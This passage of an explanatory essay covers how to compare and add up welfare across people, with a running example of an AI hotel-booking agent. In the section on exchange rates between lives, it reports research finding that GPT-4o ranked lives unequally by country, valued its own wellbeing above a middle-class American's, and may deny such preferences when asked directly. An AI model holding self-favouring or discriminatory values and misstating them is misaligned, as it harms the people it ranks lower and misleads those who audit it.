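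But the observer needs a common scale before taking the average. An observer who thinks Chloe's feelings are three times as strong would use the tripled scores and get averages of 7.5 and 8.5. Harsanyi expected observers to agree if they knew enough about what gives people their tastes and feelings. Nobody knows that much yet, so the exercise makes an observer's assumptions easier to see but doesn't test them.

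Two years later Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to avoid the problem. Suppose each person ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the evaluator. Suppose also that the evaluator is indifferent between two options whenever everyone affected is. Then the evaluator must rank options by a weighted sum:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is the weight on it. The theorem shows that the formula must be a sum, but it doesn't determine the weights. Tripling Chloe's scores and dividing her weight by three gives the same ranking, so equal weights have no special meaning until someone chooses the scales.

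Critics such as Sen and the economist John Weymark also question whether the formula adds up welfare. The U's represent people's choices between gambles. Other numbers, such as the logarithms of the U's when the U's are positive, rank the options in the same order, and the theorem doesn't show that the U's measure welfare better than those numbers do.

### Stretching everyone to the same range

*Relative utilitarianism*, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens formalized in 1999, rescales each person's scores so that their best option gets 1 and their worst gets 0, then adds up the scores. Tripling Chloe's original scores no longer matters, because the rescaling cancels it out.

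If there are only two options and people disagree about them, each gets a 1 and a 0, so Ana and Chloe tie. Adding a third option can break the tie in either direction, even though the third option never wins.

| Third option | First option, rescaled | Second option, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Ana scores it 2, Chloe 0 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Ana scores it −2, Chloe 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

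An agent that used this method could therefore change its verdict by searching for one more hotel. Fixing the list of options in advance would prevent this, but someone would have to decide what belongs on the list.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If Ana merely likes a sea view and Chloe needs a room she can enter in a wheelchair, both their scales still run from 0 to 1. A related problem is that people who have learned to expect little may reach the top of their scale with far less than someone with expensive tastes needs.

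### Money, health and life satisfaction

Another approach is to estimate how much money each person would need, at one fixed set of prices, to be as well off as they are now. Economists call this amount *money metric utility*. It lets an evaluator compare people who face different prices, but adding up the results treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. The totals can also depend on which prices the evaluator fixes. Paul Samuelson, who helped develop the measure, called adding it up across people a "perversion".

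Health scales make a similar assumption about years of life. The QALY scale uses the same two fixed points, full health and being dead, for every patient. This makes it a form of relative utilitarianism, with those points replacing each person's best and worst options. Many people accept this because it values a year of full health equally for rich and poor. But a year in full health may still be worth more to one person than to another.

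People rate their own life satisfaction, so one person's 7 may describe the same life as another's 5. Researchers can partly check for this by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary person. Even if everyone used the scale the same way, its steps might not be equally valuable. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) argues that defenders of equal steps confuse how people space the numbers with how much they value each step. People may space the numbers evenly when they describe their lives and still care more about moving from 3 to 4 than from 7 to 8. Earlier research that asked people to trade time for satisfaction found a mild pattern of this kind. Adding up points would then slightly undervalue help for the least satisfied.

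### A common unit

In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that comparing two people's utilities seemed impossible because there was no "outside thing" to measure both against. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, August 2026) describes what such a thing would have to be.

Suppose Ana's and Chloe's welfare scores each equal the woman's money in dollars plus what her room is worth to her in dollars. An extra dollar then raises either woman's score by one, so the scores share a unit, the dollar. If someone triples Chloe's scale, an extra dollar raises her score by three and Ana's by one, so the scores no longer share a unit.

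The unit need not be a real good. Caradonna and Raines allow any adjustable change to the state of the world, which they call a *virtual commodity*. Examples are increasing everything a person consumes by the same percentage, or shifting probability from bad outcomes to good ones. They write φₜ(x) for the state x after adding t units of the commodity. Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding two units and then three must be the same as adding five. The commodity is a unit for a utility function u if, wherever the change is possible,

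u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

A group's utilities are *interpersonally comparable* if one commodity satisfies this equation for everyone.

Caradonna and Raines's first theorem shows that choosing a unit fixes a person's utility scale except for its starting point, so differences in utility can be compared between people but levels cannot. Their second theorem shows that an evaluator must rank outcomes by adding up utilities if the evaluator uses only these differences and otherwise meets conditions close to Arrow's, including that everyone counts equally. Earlier economists proved similar results by assuming that differences were comparable, whereas Caradonna and Raines derive the comparisons from the unit.

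According to the third theorem, leaving aside some irregular cases, a group's utilities are comparable if, at every possible state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. If Ana and Chloe cared only about which of them got the good room, no change could please both, so they would have no common unit. To have one, they need something else that both want, such as money.

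Most people want many of the same things, which creates the opposite problem of too many possible units for comparing their welfare. Suppose Ana would pay $20 for a quiet night and Chloe would pay $60. An agent is considering a deal that gives Ana $30 and costs Chloe $45.

| Unit | Ana | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | +30 | −45 | −15 |
| Quiet nights | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.75 |

The deal does net harm when measured in dollars and net good when measured in quiet nights. Both units are valid for both women, and nothing in their preferences favours one unit over the other.

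Caradonna and Raines's fourth theorem limits this freedom for groups whose preferences are varied enough and fit together in a certain additive way. For such a group, all the possible common units belong to one family described by a short list of numbers. If people rank gambles by expected utility, the family includes the units behind Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism, and a rule named after John Nash that multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. The other units in the family are mixtures of these types. The methods therefore disagree because they use different units, and an evaluator still has to give a reason for choosing one.

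They also show that money at fixed prices may fail to provide a common unit. In their example, a government must tax one of two goods, and three households spend different shares of their income on each. Either tax would raise the same revenue. The tax on the first good does more damage than the tax on the second when measured in money at a fixed set of prices (1.55 against 1.31), but less when measured in a common unit based on percentage changes in consumption (0.65 against 0.88).

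The taxes cost the households the same total number of dollars at current prices, so how they compare depends on the choice of measure. The percentage unit counts a 1% loss equally for everyone, so a dollar counts half as much for a household with twice the income. Someone who rejects that judgement could reject the unit, even though it is mathematically permissible.

Caradonna and Raines show when an evaluator can consistently treat two people's gains as measured on one scale. They do not claim to measure how happy anyone feels, because they start from people's rankings of outcomes, which contain no information about the strength of feelings. If Chloe had the same preferences as Ana but felt every joy and disappointment twice as intensely, any common unit would give them the same differences in utility. The theory would therefore not have settled Robbins's disagreement with the Brahmin,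 who was making a claim about feelings.

A dollar scale also has to be consistent for each person before it can be used to compare people. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether language models meet this condition when they estimate what flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms are worth to someone. The test assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price. If no single set of dollar values can explain a model's average answers to different kinds of question, at least some of the answers must be wrong. A model could pass this test and still be wrong about what the person wants.

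### Rescaling reward models

Developers who train a language model to satisfy several groups face the same problem. They may train a separate reward model on each group's preferences and then combine the scores. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how often a rater prefers one response to the other. A gap of one point means the rater picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. A group whose members choose consistently therefore gets widely spaced scores, even if none of them cares much about the outcome.

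Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, describe three ways in which developers adjust the scores.

| Adjustment | What it does |
|---|---|
| Subtract the minimum | Gives each reward model's worst response a score of 0 |
| Subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation | Gives every reward model the same average and spread |
| Subtract β · log E[exp(r/β)] | Makes the ranges of different reward models overlap on every prompt |

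In the last row, r is the reward, E is the average over responses from the original model, and β controls how far training may move the model away from its original behaviour. Wang and colleagues use this version to combine models already trained separately for each group. They choose the mix under which the worst-off group does best. Without an adjustment, if one reward model's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 20, the first group always appears worst off, and the second group's scores have little effect on the mix.

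Two of the adjustments only shift the scores. They help to compare levels, as a rule about the worst-off group requires, but leave the differences between each reward model's scores unchanged. They don't help a developer who adds up the scores, because a reward model with scores three times as widely spaced would still have three times the influence. Dividing by the standard deviation equalises the spread but, like relative utilitarianism, assumes that each group has about the same amount at stake.

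### Exchange rates between lives

A language model can also imply comparisons that no developer chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of choosing the first, and then fitted a score to each outcome. For outcomes such as saving N lives in a given country, they fitted a curve:

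U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

The values of a and b differ between countries. The exchange rate between two countries is how many lives in one country get the same score as a given number of lives in the other.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave about ten lives in the United States the same score as one in Japan. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

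The ratios look dramatic because the curve is logarithmic. Going from ten lives to a hundred adds only as much to the score as going from one to ten, so a modest gap between two countries' scores can correspond to a large difference in the number of lives.

A more basic objection is that the model had to state a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the same countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, the model chose "no preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score.

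The test used average ratings rather than fitted exchange rates, so it did not repeat the original calculation. The neutral answers could also reflect training to give acceptable responses. A choice between saving groups of different sizes would be more revealing, because a model that values lives equally should always save the larger group.

Other models also often decline to take sides when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

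A model's answers also depend on the task in which the question appears. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their scores was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The amount of money equivalent to a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

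These figures are ratios of scores, with "no change" as zero, so they are not directly comparable with the ten American lives. They still show that a single exchange rate per model is too simple. In a separate test on rankings of countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons for one model, whereas rewording the question did so in only 10%. Leaving out the context did not give a neutral result either, since the answers without context often differed more from the other answers than those differed from each other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to visa processing and emergency triage, and measures how hints in the prompt shift a model's implicit exchange rate between groups, such as rich and poor people.

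It is also unclear how far these preferences affect what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preference scores for seven models, and the scores predicted 94% of the models' other choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country, if their entry was the best. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

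This is good evidence that the models did not work harder for the people they ranked higher, but weaker evidence about an agent that has to choose between people. Deciding whose booking to cancel is much more like answering the original "A" or "B" question than entering a writing contest, and the agent often has no neutral option.

### The value of an hour

An agent is more likely to face a choice between two people's time than between two people's lives. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for delaying an appointment by 60 minutes. The researchers varied only the user's country, across all 193 members of the United Nations, and the payment, from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents. For each country, they estimated the payment at which the model switched from refusing to accepting. They repeated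 the experiment with three wordings of the question.

| Model | Average for Africa | Average for Europe | Europe ÷ Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 2.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 1.1 |

All five models put the highest price on an hour in Europe, and four of them put the lowest on an hour in Africa. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, differences in average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries. Relative to national output per person, the models most often set low values for an hour in Asia and South America.

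Some of the numbers depend heavily on wording. Mistral Large 3's averages for the continents were between $9 and $18 under two of the wordings, but it gave $25 for every country under the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave $25 for most countries under that wording. The limits on the offers also distort the results, because any value above $25 counts as $25 and any value below $1 counts as $1. GLM-5.2's average for Africa may therefore be too high and the true gap wider.

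He and colleagues do not say which values would be fair, and the dollar figures alone are not enough to decide. If a dollar matters 5.7 times as much to a typical user in Africa as to one in Europe, then $1.10 and $6.30 represent the same amount of welfare, and GLM-5.2 is treating the two users' hours as equal. If a dollar matters equally to both, GLM-5.2 is valuing the African user's hour at less than a fifth of the European user's. The researchers also made every offer in US dollars, without adjusting for what a dollar buys locally.

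The difference matters in practice when an agent uses such figures to decide who should wait. An agent that scheduled a call using GLM-5.2's averages to minimize the total dollar cost would make someone in Africa wait five hours ($5.50) rather than make someone in Europe wait one ($6.30).

The same assumption affects Ana's booking, where the site users' $10 loss comes from pricing their time at $18 an hour. If they all lived in Africa and an evaluator used GLM-5.2's average instead, the same wait would count as a loss of about 61 cents.

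## Adding up gains and losses

After putting everyone's welfare on one scale, an evaluator has to combine the scores into a verdict using a social welfare function. This function determines how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone who is badly off.

### Four ways to combine welfare

In these formulas, u₁ is the first person's welfare, u₂ is the second's, and so on up to uₙ.

| Function | Formula | Treatment of the worst off |
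|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | Their gains count the same as anyone's |
| Priority-weighted sum | W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ) | Their gains count for more, but larger gains to others can outweigh them |
| Nash product | W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ | A 1% gain counts the same for everyone, so one point counts for more the less a person has |
| Maximin | W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, … uₙ | Only the worst-off person counts |

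In the priority-weighted sum, g is a function that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases, such as the square root. Suppose an agent can divide hotel rooms between Ana and Chloe in four ways.

| Option | Ana | Chloe | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 5.47 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 18 | 5.74 | 56 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 5.61 | 60 | 6 |
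| 4 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 5.29 | 49 | 7 |

Each function picks a different option. The plain sum picks option 1, which leaves Chloe with almost nothing, and maximin picks option 4, which has the lowest total.

The functions differ only in how strongly they favour the worse off. The economist Anthony Atkinson described a family of formulas that covers all four:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The rule ranks outcomes by the sum of people's points when γ is 0, and by the sum of the square roots of their points when γ is ½. As γ approaches 1, the rule approaches ranking by the product of their points, and as γ grows without limit, it approaches maximin. If Ana has 16 points and Chloe has 4, a small gain for Chloe counts twice as much as the same gain for Ana under the square root, and four times as much under the product.

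The *Pigou-Dalton principle* is a common test for such formulas. Suppose welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, the total stays the same, and the giver doesn't end up below where the receiver started. The strict version requires the outcome to count as better, and the weak version requires only that it count as no worse. The square root and the product pass the strict version as long as everyone's welfare is positive. The plain sum and maximin pass only the weak version, because such transfers never change the sum and change the maximin result only when they help the worst-off person.

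The product of people's welfare stops making sense as a measure when welfare can be negative, since two people at −3 would score +9. It therefore suits deals from which everyone gains. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a version of it to train a language model, maximising √(U × L), where U is a score for the user and L is one for the model. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.5, although both pairs have the same average. The training therefore favours raising the lower score. But L combines the quality of the answer, its length and how well the model reasoned, so it does not measure welfare in the sense used here. The formula also leaves out everyone outside the conversation, apart from a safety check within the quality score.

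### Weighting dollars by income

The figures for Ana's booking are in dollars, and a dollar probably adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. *Distributional weights* correct for this. A common weight is a reference income divided by the person's income. With a reference income of $40,000, Ana's weight is 40,000 / 80,000 = 0.5 and Chloe's is 40,000 / 20,000 = 2.

| Party | Change | Weight | Weighted change |
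|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +$60 | 0.5 | +30 |
| Ben | +$20 | 1 | +20 |
| Chloe | −$30 | 2 | −60 |
| Other site users | −$10 | 1 | −10 |
| Sum | +$40 | | −20 |

The verdict reverses. The agent did the same thing, but the booking now does more harm than good.

These weights follow from simply adding up welfare, if welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 1% raise adds the same welfare for everyone. An evaluator can therefore use them without caring about equality. Multiplying everyone's yearly incomes together also counts against the booking, which lowers the product by about 0.05%. The booking is worse under maximin too, because Chloe has the lowest income and loses from it. An evaluator who wanted to give extra priority to people with low welfare would have to weight Chloe's loss even more heavily.

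Economists are unsure how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. They measure this with a number called the *elasticity of marginal utility* (η), and the weight becomes (40,000 / income)^η. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, which uses the number to compare people today with richer people in the future, assumes a value of 1.0 but also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

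| η | Ana's weight | Chloe's weight | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +40 |
| 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.59 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −20 |
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 2.46 | −40 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 2.83 | −54 |

The booking fails at all three values of η that HM Treasury mentions, and passes only if η is below about 0.67. It also fails with η at 1 if the baseline is changed so that Ana would otherwise have searched by hand with an even chance of getting the room. The weighted sum is then 15 + 10 − 30 − 10 = −15.

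A payment of $14 from Ana to Chloe would be enough to make the weighted sum positive, though, because each dollar lowers the sum by 0.5 through Ana's loss and raises it by 2 through Chloe's gain. The booking's weighted sum is therefore negative only because nobody compensates Chloe.

Weights can also adjust for low income twice. The worked case prices everyone's time at $18 an hour. Suppose the site's other users earned only $20,000 and would pay $9 an hour to save time. At that rate their loss would be $5, which a weight of 2 would raise to 10. A standard price already values poor people's time above what they would pay, so applying the weight to that price would adjust a second time and give 20.

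### What governments do

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) briefly encouraged such weights in Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on assessing regulations. The 2023 revision let agencies weight costs and benefits by income and suggested an η of 1.4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025), OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) was written by someone who worked in 2024 on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

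Britain has moved slightly the other way. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the new Green Book's stronger encouragement to use distributional weights where they are relevant, but London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* notes that the new edition repeats the importance of distributional and spatial analysis without adding major guidance on it. The UK government also tells officials to match the effort they put into an appraisal to the size of the proposal. By that standard, a company whose agent makes millions of hotel bookings could reasonably survey the incomes of the people affected, though a survey would be excessive for judging a single booking.

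The main argument for weights is that leaving them out is also a choice. An unweighted sum counts a dollar the same no matter who gains or loses it, and since richer people can pay more for the same thing, the sum tends to favour what they want.

Many economists would still keep weights out of the main calculation. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the nine experts who reviewed the American proposal thought fundamental parts of its approach to distribution were ill-advised. In *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist wants the primary estimates to use ordinary market values, with effects on particular groups shown alongside them. Decision-makers can then see how much efficiency they would give up for a fairer distribution, which a single weighted total hides.

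Weights can also justify waste. With the weights above, taking $4 from Ana to give Chloe $1 leaves the weighted sum unchanged, even though $3 has disappeared. Taxes and benefits could usually move money from rich to poor with less waste, so critics prefer to leave redistribution to them. This is a good argument for a government that controls both regulations and taxes, but a weaker one when evaluating Ana's agent, because the evaluator can't change the tax system and knows that nobody will repay Chloe.

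The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) points out that researchers know little about the value of a dollar to people with very high or very low incomes, so analysts must choose arbitrary income thresholds for their weights. It argues that agreeing on thresholds matters more than which ones analysts choose, because shared thresholds would make analyses comparable. The choice sometimes changes the results noticeably, particularly when the costs or benefits fall mostly on the richest or poorest people.

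For Ana's booking, an evaluator should report both +40 and −20 and say which value of η produced the second figure. Reporting only one would hide that the choice of η determines whether the result is positive or negative.

### Headaches and lives

Adding up losses also lets many tiny ones outweigh a large one. If Ana's agent had delayed a million people by two seconds each, their combined loss would be $10,000, and Chloe's $30 would hardly matter. Some philosophers doubt that small losses to different people add up this way.

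Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from Alastair Norcross that compares three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have a moderate headache.
- Five million people each face a one in a million risk of death.

Most people consider the death worse than any number of headaches. The headaches seem worse than the risk, because people happily drive to a pharmacy for painkillers even though driving might carry a risk of that size. But if the risk comes from poisonous gas in a city, it seems worse than the single death, since it would kill five people on average. These judgments therefore rank the three events in a circle.

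Someone who adds up harms can break the circle by accepting that enough headaches are worse than a death, as Norcross does. Suppose a headache lowers a person's health by a tenth for one day and a premature death takes away 40 years of full health. One death then does as much harm as 146,000 headaches, so five million headaches are far worse. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept.

Beckers and colleagues argue that there is no circle, because people judge the two risks differently. They propose multiplying each possible harm by a weight that depends on its probability:

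weighted expected harm = Σ w(P) × harm

P is the probability of each possible situation, and w converts it into a weight. People know from experience that they usually survive a drive, so they treat the risk as almost zero. They exaggerate a risk of the same size when it comes from a new and frightening gas. The two risks therefore have different weighted harms.

This is a plausible account of how people react but a poor guide to what an agent should do. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a carmaker must choose how fast its driverless cars go. Driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million chance of a fatal crash per trip, and driving 20% slower halves that risk. People prefer the faster car, and giving tiny probabilities zero weight makes that choice count as less harmful. But over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 500 more people. Beckers and colleagues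 also mention Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11, 2001, attacks, which significantly increased deaths.

Probability weights also don't capture people's dislike of singling out a victim. Harming one person for certain has the same expected harm as giving each of 1,000 people a 0.1% risk of the same harm, but most people find the first policy worse. If people treat a 0.1% risk as 0.5%, the weighted harm is 5 for spreading the risk and 1 for picking a victim, so under this rule picking a victim comes out better. Treating small risks as zero reverses this, but then a risk spread thinly enough is ignored entirely. Beckers and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide when to follow people's reactions and when to correct them.

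### Killing one person to save five

Simply adding up gains and losses also seems to justify using one person for the benefit of others. In a standard example, Billy is walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. Taking Billy's organs would kill him but save all five. An agent that cancelled a stranger's flight to seat a family of five would make a similar trade with much lower stakes.

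Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by minimising harm instead of maximising welfare. If each person's default is the outcome their present health would lead to, taking Billy's organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody, because the patients were already dying.

However, this answer depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues took being cured as the default in their example of two treatments for a disease. If being cured is also the default here, leaving Billy alone would harm five people and killing him would harm one, so minimising harm would mean killing him. The formula protects Billy only if the evaluator has already decided that the patients have no claim to his organs.

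Under the harm penalty from Richens and colleagues, with doing nothing as the default, killing Billy to save five people scores 5 − 1 − λ, where λ is the degree of harm aversion. The penalty therefore rules out killing him only if λ is above 4. If his body could save 20 people, λ would have to be above 19. A large enough benefit can always outweigh the penalty, so protecting Billy in every case requires a fixed limit on what anyone may do to him.

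### Justifying an act to each person

*Contractualists* reject adding up altogether. They hold that an act is permissible only if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version, each person may object only on their own behalf. One compares the strongest individual objections in pairs, regardless of how many people share each one. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. The station should interrupt the broadcast to rescue him, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses nearly as much as he does.

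On this view, the site users' one-cent losses don't affect whether Ana's booking is permissible, even if there are a million users. Only Ana's and Chloe's objections count. Ana would lose $60 if she had to give up the room, and Chloe loses $30 if Ana takes it, so the booking is permissible. With the income weights, Chloe's loss becomes 60 and Ana's becomes 30, so the booking is not permissible. Under contractualism, the evaluator therefore doesn't need to add up losses but still has to compare them between people.

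Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualism fails for ordinary risky activities such as driving or building bridges. Whether it permits these activities depends on what people know when they object.

If people know only their chances, almost everyone will accept the rules that give them the best prospects. As long as the risks are spread evenly, those rules also do the most good in total, so contractualists end up adding up gains and losses. If people also know how things will turn out for them, anyone who will die during a bridge's construction will reject the bridge, and someone will have a similar objection to almost anything useful. Fried concludes that rules for risky conduct have to let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

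Fried's argument concerns accidental bodily injury, and it has less force in the case of Ana's booking. Ana's and Chloe's losses are similar in size, so comparing them in pairs doesn't rule out every action. Fried also allows for cases where people know in advance that the risks are uneven. People who search by hand would know this if they always lost to agents. An evaluator can accept Fried's argument about bridges and still take their objection seriously.

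### Protecting groups

Beckers and colleagues also propose a way to add up harm while discouraging policies that burden one group disproportionately. The evaluator lists the groups to protect in advance, sums everyone's harm, and adds a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the overall average by more than β.

Suppose 100 of a booking site's 1,000 users search by hand, and agents cost each of them $30 while harming nobody else. The average harm is $30 in that group and $3 overall, a difference of $27. If β is $20, the penalty applies. If the same losses fell on 100 users picked at random, the total would still be $3,000, but there would probably be no penalty.

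The proposal leaves the most important choices open, including which groups to list. An evaluator who doesn't list "people who search by hand" won't detect that agents burden them. Listing every small set of people, which Beckers and colleagues suggest as a possibility, would make Chloe a group of one, and the penalty would then apply to almost any action that seriously harms someone. A policy that exceeds β by one cent also receives the full penalty α, the same as one that exceeds it by $1,000. If every available policy burdens some listed group, all of them receive the penalty and the choice depends only on the plain sum.

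They also suggest treating a range of outcomes as neither harm nor benefit. If guests at a child's birthday party normally spend $15 to $20 on a present, anything in that range is what people expect. Similarly, an extra two seconds would not harm the site's users if the page still loaded within the normal range. This fits everyday judgement, but it would leave out the 33 minutes that each user would lose over a thousand such bookings.

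Beckers and colleagues say that choosing the defaults, probability weights and fairness settings will take further philosophical and empirical work.

### A floor under each person's welfare

A limit on how badly anyone may do is easier to state than a group penalty. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build such a limit into a model. Theirs kept people from doing worse than they would under random choice.

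They describe each option by its features and each person by how much they value each feature. They then summarise everything the model does in an *impact vector*, a list with one number per feature:

impact = average of (probability of picking the first option − ½) × (difference in features)

The average covers all the choices the model will face. Subtracting ½ makes random choice the baseline. A person's welfare is the sum, across all features, of their value for each feature multiplied by the model's impact on it.

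Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between a quiet room on the edge of town and a noisy one in the centre. Ana values quiet at 5 and a central location at 1, while Chloe values them at 1 and 3. If the model always picks the quiet room, its impact is +½ on quiet and −½ on central location. Ana's welfare is 5 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 2, and Chloe's is 1 × ½ − 3 × ½ = −1.

| Lowest welfare allowed | How often the model picks the quiet room | Ana | Chloe | Total |
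|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| −0.5 | 75% | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the total makes Chloe worse off than random choice would. A floor of zero protects her but leaves the model choosing at random, so Ana gains nothing either. In this example, each half point of protection for Chloe lowers total welfare by half a point. In general, as the floor rises in equal steps, each step lowers total welfare by at least as much as the one before.

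The floor can be different for each person. For example, a developer might let nobody lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained. A very low floor has no effect and leaves the plain sum, while the highest floor that everyone can reach gives the same protection as maximin. A developer can choose a floor between the two and see how much it lowers the total.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe an opposite limit, under which accommodating one person may not push the average welfare of everyone else more than a set amount below a reference level. With only Ana and Chloe, applying this limit to Ana's preferences is the same as setting a floor for Chloe. In a large group, the limit and the floor can conflict, because the floor gives extra weight to someone with unusual preferences and the limit gives that person less weight than others. In the data on AI responses, removing a person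 the floor protected made everyone else better off, so the people who most need a floor may also be the ones the limit would restrain.

Under a third rule, people accept a loss if the gain to society is large enough. The parameter γ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures their public spirit. Someone accepts a loss if (1 − γ) × their loss is no more than γ × the average gain. The average gain from Ana's booking is $40 / 1,003, or about four cents. With γ at ½, the site's users would accept losing a cent each, but Chloe would not accept losing $30 unless γ were above 0.998. This matches the common view that people should put up with a slightly slow page for other people's convenience, but perhaps not with losing a room.

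The researchers tested the floor, but not the other two limits, on choices that people had made in earlier studies. They also tested a rule that decides each question by the preference of a randomly chosen person. That rule gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, whereas in a plain sum people can increase their influence by overstating how much they care. The table shows how far total welfare under the random rule fell below the highest possible total. The margin is the average gap between the share of people who favoured the more popular option and the share who favoured the other.

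| What people chose between | Average margin | Total welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for a kidney transplant | 66 points | 15.7% |
| AI responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Groups of people to save in a crash | 41 points | 41.8% |

Preventing exaggeration led to larger losses where people disagreed more. In the data on AI responses, the rule that prevented it still left some people worse off than random choice would have.

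These results measure whether a model does what the people surveyed want, which can differ from the welfare of the people it affects. In the kidney study, respondents chose between patients, so a floor would protect respondents from a policy they disliked but would not help a patient who didn't get a kidney. For a booking agent, the floor would have to cover Chloe as well as the agent's users.

Estimates of who imposes costs on whom are also often unreliable. When Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this separately from two halves of each person's answers, the results correlated at 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.39 for AI responses and 0.08 for the crash dilemmas. A cost limit based on the last two would often restrain the wrong people. The welfare estimates were more robust when the researchers allowed for more complicated preferences. Such preferences clearly fitted better only in the kidney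 data, where assuming simple ones lost about 1% of total welfare.

### Developers' written rules

AI companies mostly tell their models how to weigh harm in words instead of formulas. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) lists factors to consider when a request could cause harm. They include:

- how likely the harm is
- how severe it is, and whether anyone can reverse it
- how many people it affects
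- how much Claude's help adds to what is already available
- whether the people at risk have consented
- how directly Claude would be responsible

Most of these considerations have a counterpart in the formulas. An expected sum multiplies likelihood, severity and the number of people affected, and what Claude's help adds depends on the baseline. Consent and responsibility are harder to express as numbers, but they help explain why killing Billy seems wrong. The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Like a floor, these prohibitions hold even when breaking them would bring larger benefits.

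The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same request, and says some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one requester in a million would misuse them. This is closer to calculating expected harm than to using probability weights that treat small risks as zero, such as those that excuse fast driving.

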